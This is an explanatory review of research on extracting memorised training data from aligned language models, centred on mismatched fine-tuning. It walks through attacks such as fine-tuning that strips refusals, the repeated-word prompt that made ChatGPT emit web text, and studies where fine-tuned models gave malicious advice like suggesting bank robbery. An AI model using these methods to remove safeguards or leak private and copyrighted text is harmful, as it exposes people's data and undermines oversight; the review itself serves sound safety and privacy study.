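# Mismatched fine-tuning as a test of what aligned language models still memorise

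## Memorisation, extraction and alignment: the background

Mismatched supervised fine-tuning tests for text that an aligned language model memorised in training but no longer reproduces when asked. An aligned model is one that its developer has trained to follow instructions and to decline some requests. The tester trains such a model a little further, on questions paired with answers to other questions, and then checks whether it emits long passages that match its original training data. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the procedure for models whose ordinary outputs contain almost no copied text.

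Privacy was the first reason to run tests of this kind. Training sets taken from the web contain names, telephone numbers and e-mail addresses, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered personal details of dozens of people from ChatGPT. Copyright became a reason later. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's GPT models had memorised its articles, and OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. Part of the dispute is about where the copy is. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorised an article is itself a "copy" under United States copyright law, regardless of what its users type. They take no position on whether that copy infringes.

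Developers' claims to have removed a text from a model also need checking. European data-protection law includes a "right to be forgotten", and researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that aim to remove particular examples from a trained model. A claim of removal is about what the model contains internally, so asking the model questions in a chat window is a poor way to test it.

### From pretraining to alignment

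A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, using a very large set of numbers called weights. A separate procedure then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model trained on fairy tales is likely to give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a".

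In pretraining, the developer runs the model over billions or trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its weights to give a higher probability to the token that really came next. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given half a news report, for example, it writes a plausible other half. The training objective does not distinguish between learning how news reports go in general and memorising one report, and Nasr and colleagues found that passages with many duplicates in the training data are the easiest to extract.

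Alignment is a further stage of training. Developers commonly combine reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs of the sort that human raters prefer, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on pairs of inputs and target outputs. For a single pair, the loss is:

$$\ell_\theta(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

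Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input and y_t for token t of the target output y, which is T tokens long. SFT minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs. The loss is high when the model gives the target tokens low probability. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't depend on whether y is a true or even relevant answer to x, so the same loss can train a model on good answers, on refusals or, in the mismatched case, on answers to different questions.

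Alignment also changes the form of the input. A chat template uses fixed markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and the model's output always starts after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A user therefore cannot simply give the model half a sentence and have it continue from where the sentence breaks off. Nasr and colleagues count this as the first obstacle to extracting training data from ChatGPT, and evasion as the second. When they asked ChatGPT to continue a passage about the BBC that it had memorised, it replied that they had not supplied complete information about the number of staff.

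### Memorisation and extraction

Writers often use "memorisation" and "extraction" interchangeably, which causes much confusion. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes memorisation as a fact about the model, meaning that a piece of training data is stored in some form in the weights. Extraction is a fact about outputs, meaning that the model reproduces the memorised text. Extraction requires memorisation, but a model can memorise plenty of text without that text being extracted. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy. Google holds complete scans of the books and lets readers search them for short snippets, but it permanently withholds one page in ten from that view, even though those pages are still in the database.

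Nobody can yet read a memorised paragraph off a model's weights, so researchers measure memorisation by extraction. Ko and colleagues adopt an extraction-based definition from Nasr and colleagues. A language model M has *extractably memorised* a fragment y of its training text if an adversary with no direct access to the training data can construct a prompt p that makes the model reproduce y exactly, so that M(p) = y.

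Discoverable memorisation, an older measure, requires access to the training data because it prompts the model with the true opening of a training passage and checks whether the rest follows. Nasr and colleagues compared it with random prompting on GPT-Neo 6B, an openly documented base model. Of the 5,010 passages that the model completed from their true openings, random prompts recovered only 1,799, even after several hundred billion tokens of output. Random prompts also recovered 618 passages that the true openings had missed. So each method undercounts memorisation, even without alignment to hinder extraction.

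### Why fifty tokens

A match between output and training data does not show memorisation if it is short enough to arise by chance. To find a safe length, Nasr and colleagues took news articles written after the largest public training sets were compiled and measured their overlap with older text. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be conservative. Fifty tokens, roughly 37 English words, has since become the usual minimum. Cooper defends it against a study of novels that counted runs of only five words.

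A long match is unlikely to be a coincidence because each extra word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued. If a fluent model has an even chance of guessing each next token of a text it was never trained on, it will match five tokens in a row about once in 32 tries, and fifty in a row less than once in 10¹⁵ tries. Chance matches are more likely in predictable prose. If the chance per token is 0.8, as it might be in a legal notice, a fifty-token match comes up about once in 70,000 tries, and these experiments can involve a great many tries. A fifty-token threshold therefore makes coincidence unlikely in ordinary text but does not rule it out in boilerplate.

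Ko and colleagues report three versions of the measure. VM@50 requires 50 consecutive tokens identical to a training text, while M5@50 and M10@50 allow up to five and ten differing tokens, respectively, within the span. They also exclude matches in which fewer than a tenth of the tokens are distinct, since a long run of one repeated word is not evidence of memorisation.

Even a long match does not show memorisation when the prompt contains the matching text. Cooper gives the example of a chatbot that repeats the first sentence of *Harry Potter* when the user supplies it, which doesn't show that the chatbot memorised the book. The length threshold also has no legal standing. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a 1982 ruling that the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug were enough to infringe copyright. Some memorised items are also too short to meet the threshold, such as an e-mail address, which may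 be ten tokens long. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests recall of such addresses, so it guards against lucky guesses by comparing two models instead.

### What a low extraction rate leaves open

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a hope that alignment would reduce the risk of extraction. Early results seemed to support this. In the 2023 study, Nasr and colleagues generated 50 million tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo, the aligned model they tested as ChatGPT, by asking it to repeat and continue short random snippets. Only 0.02% of those tokens were part of a 50-token match with a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The figure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably comparable model, was at least 0.85%, about forty times higher.

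The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* argues that "chat alignment hides memorization" without removing it. A different kind of prompt made gpt-3.5-turbo drop its chat style, and about $200 worth of queries then yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data.

Ko and colleagues' baseline figures show the same drop between two closely related open models. They prompted each model 500 times with five-token snippets of Wikipedia. Verbatim matches appeared in 8.6% of outputs from Llama 2 (70B), a base model from Meta, and in 0.0% of outputs from its aligned counterpart, Llama 2-Chat (70B). Chat training may have overwritten the passages or only stopped the model from emitting them. Li and colleagues call such content "hidden", a word they use only to describe behaviour, because low direct recall does not show whether the content was deleted or is still stored intact.

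In an invented example, a parish newsletter once printed a 200-word recipe for pickled quinces. Model A's pretraining data include forty copies of the recipe, and model B's include none. The models are otherwise identical and go through the same alignment training. When asked for the newsletter's recipe, each gives a competent recipe for pickled quinces, but not in the newsletter's wording. A hundred requests to each model produce no 50-token match with the original, so an outside observer cannot tell which model was trained on it.

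The tester now fine-tunes both models on the same few hundred trivia questions, none of them about quinces, and gives each the first five words of the recipe. Model A reproduces the next eighty tokens of the newsletter exactly. Model B writes another plausible recipe, whose longest overlap with the newsletter is six tokens. The eighty tokens from Model A were in neither the prompt nor the trivia, so the information needed to produce them must have been in its weights before the fine-tuning began.

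If model A had also failed, the tester would have learned much less. The model might never have memorised the recipe, alignment training might have overwritten it, or trivia questions might have been the wrong way to extract it. Even when the test succeeds, the text comes from the fine-tuned model, which is strictly a new model. That output is evidence of what the original model memorised only if neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompt could have supplied the text.

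### Access and controls

A tester's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the tester holds the weights and can retrain them, inspect every probability and feed in raw text without a chat template. Ko and colleagues worked this way on openly released models, omitting the template to measure the worst case. With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads training examples and can query the resulting model, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. Some providers also enforce a fixed template. Rates measured with white-box access may therefore not carry over to a commercial service, a limitation that Ko and colleagues acknowledge.

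Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter leaves the model's original weights unchanged. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 8, this requires training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter is also detachable, so a tester can train it once and attach it to another model of the same shape.

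Interpreting a test's matches also requires knowing how many it would report if there were nothing to find. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *Times*'s complaint by saying that anyone who squints at a toothpick in the right way can read the day's lead article off it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that extraction from a model is informative because most texts cannot be extracted, whatever the prompt. A negative control tests this by applying the same fine-tuning, prompts and matching rule to text the model cannot have memorised, such as books published after its training ended. Any match there is a false positive, and the false-positive rate shows how far to discount the main result.

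An exposure control keeps the text fixed and varies the model. The tester applies the same fine-tuning to two matched models, only one of which had the target content in its training data. If both improve equally, the fine-tuning has taught them the content or made them better at guessing. If only the exposed model improves, its earlier training must be part of the reason. Cooper considers changing the model a weaker control than changing the text. That seems right when the two models differ in other ways, since any of those differences could explain the gap. Li and colleagues addressed this problem by attaching identical adapters to two matched versions of one model, which they could do because they controlled which version was trained on the targets. For a commercial model, usually only the developer could produce such a pair.

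## How fine-tuning without harmful data weakens refusals

Mismatched SFT relies on the fact that a little further training can undo part of an aligned model's alignment. Researchers first measured this effect in refusals. In 2023, soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data, Qi, Zeng and colleagues asked in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* whether a customised model would still refuse the requests it had refused before fine-tuning.

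They fine-tuned that model and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small aligned model from Meta, on public datasets that people use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly pair everyday instructions with suitable answers. LLaVA-Instruct, which they used only for Llama, also includes images. Each model went through its dataset once.

Before and after the training, each model received 330 requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

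| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. Qi and colleagues kept each prompt the same before and after training, so the prompts cannot explain the rises. Training on small sets of deliberately harmful examples raised the rates much further.

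Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%. Qi and colleagues suggested that the new training might overwrite the earlier alignment training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or that training for helpfulness might work against training for harmlessness. Their experiments did not distinguish between these explanations.

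### Acceptable answers in the wrong context

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on data in which every sample was acceptable in its own domain, and the models still gave bad advice in other domains. A few unsuitable samples might explain the damage done by Alpaca and Dolly, which are broad collections, but they cannot explain this result. Advice that is right in one setting can be wrong in another. For example, a scientist should usually keep research data so that others can reproduce the work, but an app that keeps its users' sensitive data may violate their privacy.

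The experiment covered three domains. For each, GPT-5.6 Sol generated 1,000 training questions with answers, and 1,000 test questions where the same sort of answer would be unacceptable. For gender equality, the training questions covered topics such as animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal, and the test questions were about people. For physical safety, the training set described dangerous things that animals and soldiers really do, and the test questions were about the safety of ordinary people. The researchers discarded training answers that a judge model rated as misaligned, generally fewer than 1%.

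They then fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the replies from 0 to 100 for coherence and, separately, for misalignment. Replies with a misalignment score of 70 or more counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

The result for physical safety is weaker. The physical-safety rate rose from 6.9% to 18.3% and from 6.3% to 17.0% in the Qwen models. In the Llama models it started higher and rose less, from 25.8% to 31.4% and from 20.9% to 27.2%. Training the Llama models on either of the other two datasets lowered the rate, in one case from 20.9% to 10.4%. Since unrelated training can move the rate by ten points, a rise of about six is not strong evidence of context confusion in those models.

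Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to similarity between questions. In the original model, training and test questions have similar internal representations, and fine-tuning shifts both in the same direction, so a privacy question can trigger behaviour that the model learned from questions about research data. When they reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most settings. But the training loss also ended higher, at 1.32 instead of 0.94, so part of the improvement may come from learning the training data less well. Wording also contributes, since paraphrasing the test questions lowered the rates, though not to their original levels.

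The test questions were written to expose the problem, so ordinary data might not cause it. To check, Bakman and colleagues picked 391 Dolly samples in which the answer compares several options and chooses one, such as which vehicle to avoid if you are worried about a flat tyre. Models trained on these did worse on questions about fairness between groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly samples, so the effect is hard to attribute to Dolly in general.

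General safety data did not reliably reduce misalignment on privacy, even with as many as 4,000 safe examples, four times the size of the training set. Fifty good answers to privacy questions brought it back to its starting level, so a developer would have to know which domain was at risk. Bakman and colleagues' broader alignment tests showed little change, but those tests used open-ended questions and harmless requests. The study is therefore about advice carried into the wrong setting, and it leaves open whether the same models still refused harmful requests.

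### Wrong answers and irrelevant answers

Mismatched SFT trains on bad answers, so experiments with incorrect answers resemble it more closely. The degree of resemblance depends on how the answers are wrong.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious replies to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended this to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with one correct, one subtly incorrect and one obviously incorrect answer to each question. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each kind of answer in each field and tested each copy on 44 prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world.

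The copies trained on incorrect advice became misaligned, whatever the field, while those trained on correct advice did not. Subtly incorrect advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously incorrect advice.

Even the obviously incorrect answers addressed the question. Suppose a user asks how often to change a car's engine oil. A subtly incorrect answer might give an interval three times too long, with a confident remark about modern synthetic oils. An obviously incorrect one might say that the oil never needs changing. A mismatched answer might give the date of the Peace of Westphalia, which could be correct but gives the user no advice about oil changes.

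Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning that made it misaligned, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. They suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that imitating a bad one lowers the training loss by making the wrong advice in the fine-tuning data more probable. The model would then also pick up the character's other habits.

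This account gives no reason to expect the same from irrelevant answers, since a dishonest person is no more likely than an honest one to give them. The measurement is also limited here because the grader counted satirical or absurd replies as incoherent, and models trained on obviously incorrect advice produced more of them. Wang and colleagues' results therefore do not show whether mismatched SFT would make a model malicious.

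Properties of the training data other than correctness also matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on human answers to chemistry questions from StackOverflow, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Wang and colleagues also saw GPT-4o become mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten training steps on benign human-written data.

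The format of the data also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction–response pairs made from the same content did. Mismatched SFT also uses instruction–response pairs, the format that had the stronger effect, but with different content.

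### Lost refusals, broad misalignment and incoherence

These experiments measure different failures. A model that has lost its refusals gives useful answers to requests it used to decline, while a broadly misaligned model offers harmful advice in reply to innocent questions. After Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect car advice, for example, it suggested bank robbery and counterfeiting to a user who wanted money quickly. An incoherent model might instead reply with an irrelevant list of engine parts.

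Fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned even if it was never trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning on bad advice, because of a few narrow problems. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version, so losing safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, likewise treat forgetting as only a partial explanation, noting that benign data causes far less emergent misalignment than malicious data.

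Incoherence can hide the other failures. When Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca for more epochs, the harmfulness rate did not keep rising, and they suspected that the overfitted models had become worse at answering harmful requests. Wang and colleagues resampled incoherent replies. Kaczér and colleagues found that one remedy for misalignment, mixing in randomly chosen instruction data, made replies less coherent, especially when they added a lot of it. Mismatched SFT trains a model on replies that make no sense in context, so a tester who reports its effect on refusals should also report coherence.

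None of these failures is evidence of memorisation. A model that answers a request it once declined may be composing the answer from general knowledge. The judges in these studies scored harm, alignment and coherence, and a reply can score high or low on all three without copying anything. Incoherent output is particularly easy to misread, because a paragraph in the style of a legal notice can look like leaked training data even when it contains no 50-token match. Declining a prohibited request is also a different behaviour from failing to recite an article, and fine-tuning could weaken one without affecting the other.

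### Refusals and the first few tokens

It is not obvious why fine-tuning a model to summarise conversations or write database queries should affect its refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, proposes that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. If so, a small change to the opening could remove the whole refusal.

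In tests on prohibited requests, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The corresponding base model gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%. A base model's training text contains many refusals, so it can continue one. Alignment could therefore make a model look safe just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

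The 2024 paper also compares aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The difference is much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

A simple model shows how much can depend on one token. Let r be the probability that the first token of a reply begins a refusal. Let a be the chance that a reply with such a beginning nevertheless ends up answering the request, and b the same chance for a reply that begins in any other way. Then:

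$$P(\text{answer}) = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

The invented values a = 0.01 and b = 0.9 describe a model whose alignment mostly affects how it opens its replies. It answers 1% of the time after opening with a refusal and 90% of the time after any other opening. When r, the share of replies that open with a refusal, is 0.98, the model answers 2.8% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers r to 0.80 and changes nothing else, it answers 18.8% of the time, almost seven times as often, even though four in five replies still open with a refusal. If alignment had also made the model likely to stop after a bad opening, so that b was 0.05, the same fall in r would leave the answer rate at 1.8%.

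If the model always picks its most probable token, as it did in the 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues, a fall in the refusal probability r from 0.98 to 0.80 has no effect. But if a refusal is only slightly ahead of one alternative, at 0.55 to 0.45, a fall of ten percentage points reverses the order, and the model goes from always refusing to always starting with the alternative.

The 2024 experiments on benign data partly fit this account. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a summarisation dataset, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate reached 15.4% with SQL Create Context, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, but only 3.3% with GSM8k, a set of maths problems. In a separate analysis, most of the increase with Samsum and SQL Create Context came within the first ten training steps, when the rates reached 22.1% and 13.6%, not far below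 their levels after more than 600 steps.

The first tokens also produced the largest gradients, so they changed the weights the most. Qi and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because alignment makes the model very confident that a reply to a harmless request should start with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training answers go straight to a summary or a query. The correction to those openings is so large that it may also disturb the refusal openings.

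The paper's appendix shows that much of this damage was avoidable. A learning-rate warm-up starts training with very small steps and gradually increases them. With the same data and ordinary SFT, ten steps of warm-up cut the rate after Samsum from 23.4% to 3.8% and the rate after SQL Create Context from 15.4% to 3.3%. The models learned their tasks just as well. This agrees with the idea that abrupt early updates cause the damage, but it also shows that benign data need not weaken refusals much.

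The warm-up result also weakens some of the evidence that the first tokens need special protection. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that keeps the probabilities of the first five tokens close to those of the original aligned model. On Samsum, the objective gave 3.2% with warm-up, hardly better than warm-up alone, and 23.1% without it, hardly better than using neither. On SQL Create Context, the objective did work by itself, giving 2.0%. The evidence for protecting the first tokens is stronger for harmful training data, where warm-up alone did not prevent a large loss of safety.

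The same benign datasets barely affected Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, an aligned model from Google, whose rate started at 1.8% and never passed 2.9%. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma with a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama, so it is unclear from this comparison whether Gemma's alignment was more robust or the lower learning rate limited the change.

Later work suggests that alignment can reach further into a reply, depending partly on how the developer trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method, which trains on preferred and rejected replies, with a version that trains in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly.

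A model that continues a harmful reply may still have the information it would need to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that if one inserts the marker for an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, the model's internal state at that marker clearly separates harmful from harmless content. The separation is clearer the later the marker comes in the reply.

### A pull back towards pretraining

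Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that alignment is fragile because developers use far more data to pretrain a model than to align it. Further training tends to move the model back towards what it learned in pretraining, an effect they call elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small set of new data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, with higher values being worse. As the new data grow, measured by l = |D₃|/|D₂|, they derive:

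$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The Θ means that the two sides are proportional, up to constant factors. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the model's fit to the alignment data would deteriorate about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. But the derivation assumes a model trained on all three datasets together. In real fine-tuning the new data come last and usually alone, so the theorem is at best an idealisation.

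Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first is that training a model back towards an earlier stage is easier than training it forward to a later one. They saved copies of a model at successive stages of SFT, then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones and vice versa. Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions use different texts, so part of the gap may arise because the earlier copies' outputs are easier to predict.

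The other prediction is that a more heavily aligned model rebounds faster. To test this, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training performed better at first, but their performance fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

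All the rebound tests used data that directly opposed the earlier training. A model trained on unsafe replies will become less safe by learning from them, whether or not it is also returning to its pretrained state. Alpaca summaries and mismatched answers do not directly oppose refusals, so the rebound tests do not show whether such benign or irrelevant data would also move a model back towards its pretrained state.

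*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends the theory to individual training samples, states the theory's prediction that deeper alignment reverts faster. Yet when Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, it lost less of its safety under benign fine-tuning than the original model did. Both findings can be true, because Ji and colleagues vary the amount of alignment data, while Qi and colleagues vary how far into a reply the alignment reaches. But they give developers opposite advice unless "deeper" is defined.

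Zhang and colleagues compared the models more directly by scoring pretrained Qwen models and their emergently misaligned descendants on the same questions. On 320 questions about harmfulness, all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained model. The scores did correlate across questions, at about 0.3 on average, which would account for roughly a tenth of the variation. Scores also varied with the training set, though they should have been nearly the same if fine-tuning had simply restored the pretrained model. Some influence of pretraining seems to survive, but these results do not fit a straightforward return to the pretrained model.

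Even a partial return to pretrained behaviour could affect whether a model reproduces text it memorised in pretraining. But Ji and colleagues scored sentiment and safety, and a model could move back towards its pretrained behaviour on both without reproducing any training passages. Checking whether a model reproduces them requires an extraction test, such as the one Nasr and colleagues ran after fine-tuning ChatGPT.

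## Fine-tuning ChatGPT back towards text completion

In late 2023 and early 2024, Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train two of its chat models to complete text instead of replying to it. The fine-tuned models produced long passages of web text that the ordinary versions almost never produced. The experiment is the direct precursor of mismatched SFT, and Ko and colleagues later re-ran it as a baseline for their own method.

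### Why ChatGPT seemed to have memorised so little

When prompted with random snippets, base models produced much more training text than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only 0.02% of the tokens in GPT-3.5 Turbo's output matched public web text, while Nasr and colleagues found rates between 0.09% and 1.44% across nine open base models.

One explanation was that GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorised less than the open models, perhaps because it was much smaller, since larger models tend to memorise more. The researchers thought this very unlikely given how well it performed. The higher rate of memorised text from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct suggested instead that alignment was preventing GPT-3.5 Turbo from emitting such text, but this evidence was inconclusive because the researchers did not know either model's size or training data. Making GPT-3.5 Turbo itself emit the text would be much more convincing.

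They first managed this by accident in July 2023, when one of the researchers, working on an unrelated paper, noticed that the model behaved strangely if a prompt repeated the word "poem". When told to repeat the word forever, the model did so several hundred times and then produced other text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied from the web. The 2025 version of the paper reports that this method extracted 27,171 distinct passages of training data.

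However, asking a model to repeat a word was an unreliable test. The word "company" produced over 164 times as much training text as "know", and the researchers could not explain why. The method did not work on GPT-4. Open models also stopped repeating, but LLaMA 65B then emitted training text in less than 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped repeating in 44% of 3,750 outputs, and the matches came from only 23 documents. If the method produced no training text, a tester could not tell whether the model had memorised any. Testers also could not choose which text the model produced.

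### Training a chat model to finish a text

Fine-tuning was a more direct approach. If chat training had taught the model to answer messages, a little more training might teach it to continue them, as a base model does. The researchers could not remove OpenAI's chat template, but they could use fine-tuning to change how the model responded within it.

In each training example, the user's message was the first four to six tokens of a document, and the target reply was the whole document. A system prompt told the model to generate data starting with the given words. In the SFT loss, x is the opening and y is the full document, so the loss falls as the model learns to treat a message as the start of a document. For example, an ordinary chat model might respond to "The ferry to the island" by asking which island the user means. The training target would instead be something like "The ferry to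 the island leaves at nine on weekdays", followed by the rest of the timetable.

The researchers made two training sets of 1,000 examples each. One contained random documents from The Pile, a public collection of text that other developers have used for pretraining. The other contained passages that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced in the repeated-word experiment, which was good evidence that it had memorised them. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4, to which OpenAI gave the researchers limited access.

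They then gave each model 1,000 five-token snippets of Wikipedia and let it write up to 512 tokens in reply to each. They checked the outputs against their nine-terabyte collection of web text, which combines four public training sets, including The Pile. Reading the whole collection for every output would have taken far too long, so they built a suffix array, which is an index of every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a passage, a program checks whether it belongs before or after the middle of the index, discards the other half, and repeats with the half that remains. With one entry for each of nine trillion bytes, a search would take about 43 steps.

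The collection of four public datasets stands in for OpenAI's secret training data, and it misses any memorised text that those datasets lack. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs from the repeated-word experiment, they found memorised text in over 30%, whereas matching against the collection found it in about 15%. The rates below, which give the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token match, are therefore likely to be underestimates.

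| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Pile documents | After memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2-Chat (70B) | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on memorised passages, 23.7% of its 1,000 outputs contained at least one match. The tens of thousands of passages reported in the same paper come from the repeated-word method, which the researchers ran on a much larger scale.

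Nasr and colleagues describe the increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo as 210-fold in one place and more than 900-fold in another. The first figure uses the 0.08% baseline in the table, and the second appears to use the 0.02% baseline from their earlier, larger sample. The absolute rates are more informative, because a small change in a baseline this close to zero greatly changes the ratio.

The matches are mostly convincing. Half were longer than about 500 characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 71 tokens on average before the first match began, and GPT-4 wrote 104, so the models were not just finishing a sentence from the prompt. Some outputs included working web addresses with long random strings, which a model could hardly have guessed. The shortest match is less convincing. It has 50 tokens in only 58 characters, so it can't be ordinary prose and may be a list of numbers or symbols.

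Automated searches found only four telephone numbers or e-mail addresses in the outputs of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and two in those of GPT-4. In the repeated-word experiment, by contrast, 9.5% of 15,309 outputs contained one. A method that is good at extracting long passages may therefore be poor at extracting personal data.

### Did fine-tuning restore the base model?

Training on memorised passages raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score well above gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's 2.48% on the same prompts. It is not obvious that undoing chat training alone would raise it that far. Fine-tuning on these passages may also have made the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that many websites repeat, such as disclaimers and product descriptions, which models memorise most easily.

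The Llama results give some support to this idea. The memorised passages from GPT-3.5 Turbo worked twelve times as well as the random Pile documents on Llama 2-Chat, a model from a different company. This suggests that the type of text mattered, not only whether the model had memorised it. The Pile documents are a fairer test of whether text completion is enough by itself, since the researchers picked them at random, and they still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 4.27%.

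Meta released both the base and aligned versions of Llama, which allows a comparison that isn't possible with OpenAI's models. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 4.11%. Fine-tuning on memorised passages brought the aligned version to 1.44%, about a third of that. For the 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raised the aligned version's rate from 0.0% to 0.95%, about two-thirds of the base model's 1.4%. Since even a base model's rate undercounts what it has memorised, a low rate after this kind of fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has memorised little.

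It is unclear how well the Llama results carry over to ChatGPT. The researchers trained low-rank adapters on Llama because they guessed that OpenAI's service did something similar, but OpenAI had not published its method.

### Keeping the fine-tuning text out of the count

Fine-tuning can itself make a model memorise text. The two training sets were also bound to match the nine-terabyte collection, because The Pile is part of it and the researchers had used the collection to identify the memorised passages. The method would therefore have appeared very successful even if the model had only repeated its fine-tuning examples.

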